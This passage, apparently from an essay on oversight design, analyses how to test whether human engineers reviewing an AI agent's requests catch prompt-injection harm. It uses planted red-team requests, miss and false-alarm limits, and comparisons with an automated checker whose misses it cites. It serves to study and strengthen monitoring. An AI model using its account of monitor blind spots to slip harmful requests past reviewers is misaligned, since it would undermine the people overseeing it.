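Real engineers may not adjust this much, but the company can't assume the effect is small. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that drivers, too, are less likely to notice road hazards when these are rare.

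Planting requests more slowly isn't a practical way to close the gap, because even at one planted request in 1,000, which would double the real prevalence, reaching 200 would take four years. The company can instead run the trial at 2%, state that figure in every claim, and then keep planting about 50 requests a year. Engineers would miss about five of the 50 if they maintained an H of 90%, or about 14 if they adjusted like the rational overseer. Fifty requests are too few to confirm the 10% limit, but they give a good chance of noticing such a decline.

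### What each result would permit

The table applies the decision rule to four possible results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The company would approve the claim only if both limits hold.

| Misses in 200 | Miss rate | Wrongful rejections in 9,800 | F | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 70 | 0.7% (0.3–1.8%) | Supported |
| 18 | 9% (5.8–13.7%) | 70 | 0.7% (0.3–1.8%) | Undecided |
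| 40 | 20% (15.1–26.0%) | 70 | 0.7% (0.3–1.8%) | Refuted |
| 6 | 3% (1.4–6.4%) | 400 | 4.1% (2.7–6.1%) | Refuted |

With **six misses and 70 wrongful rejections**, the company can claim that its 40 engineers met both limits over ten weeks, with this version of the agent, at a prevalence of about 2%, against requests that three informed red-teamers wrote. It can't claim that prompt injection is no longer a danger, or that a more skilled attacker would fail. It also hasn't shown that H will stay above 90% at work, because H would fall from 97% to about 88% if these engineers adjusted fully to a prevalence of 0.1%.

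The result corresponds to a d′ of 4.3, far above anything in the studies of people, so the company should check again whether something revealed which requests were planted. If something did, the company needs to revise the "Test" line, and the claim is undecided until a new run.

Even a genuine success would not show that the engineers' reviews are worth the time. Anthropic's checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If the comparator did as well here, it would meet both limits by itself, approving about three harmful requests a year and wrongly rejecting about 200 sound ones. Engineers with a miss rate of 3% would stop roughly one more harmful request a year than the comparator, but they would have to read 50,000 requests to do it. An attacker who adapts may well do better against the comparator than the synthetic attempts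 did against Anthropic's checker, so the company should test the comparator on its own planted requests.

With **eighteen misses**, the company will be most tempted to overclaim. A miss rate of 9% means 4.5 harmful approvals a year, which looks like a pass, but the interval runs from about three to seven. The company can say only that the test was inconclusive, and the agent's existing restrictions stay in place.

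Repeating the trial may not help. If the engineers' true miss rate is 9%, showing that it is below 10% would take about 3,400 planted requests, spread over almost 700 engineers. Revising the "System" line is more promising. Suppose the agent rarely needs outside services, and blocking most of them would halve the number of harmful requests to 25 a year. Engineers could then miss up to 20% of them, and a miss rate of 9% would be well below that limit. This would be a new claim and would need its own trial.

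If the engineers miss forty of the planted requests, the claim is refuted. They would have stopped about 80% of them, but at that rate they would approve about ten harmful requests a year, twice what the company tolerates.

If the records show that 30 of the 40 misses involved a destination that the screen also cuts short in normal work, the company should correct the "What they see" line, repair the screen and test a new claim. If the engineers saw everything listed on that line, the company needs a different safeguard.

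It might have an automated checker screen requests before the engineers see them. If the checker were as good as Anthropic's was on overeager actions, only 8.5 of the 50 harmful requests would reach the engineers each year. They would need to catch only 41% of these, and the d′ they need would fall from 3.3 to about 1.9. This assumes that engineers are good at catching what the checker misses, but in Anthropic's experiment the checker allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers blocked only six of those. The combined arrangement therefore needs its own test, using planted requests that have already got past the checker.

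**If the engineers miss six harmful requests and wrongly reject 400 sound ones**, they meet the miss criterion but fail the false-alarm criterion. The company can claim that they miss few harmful requests under test conditions, but it can't claim that the arrangement is workable, because they would wrongly reject about 2,000 sound requests a year.

Their d′ of about 3.6 is enough to meet both limits, but they reject too readily. If they required slightly more evidence before rejecting, and so rejected only 2% of sound requests, they would still catch about 94% of harmful ones.

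F will probably fall by itself once harmful requests become rarer at work, to about 0.5% if the engineers adjust fully. But H would then fall to about 85%, so the engineers would meet the false-alarm limit and fail the miss limit. If the company uses the prevalence gap to excuse too many false alarms, it must also count the gap's effect on misses.

A more likely remedy is to revise the "What they can do" line. An engineer who is unsure about a request can only approve or reject it, and a cautious engineer will reject it. The company could let engineers hold a request while they ask whoever set the task whether it needs the action. The company would have to decide in advance how to score held requests and limit how many engineers may hold, because otherwise they could meet both criteria by holding everything.
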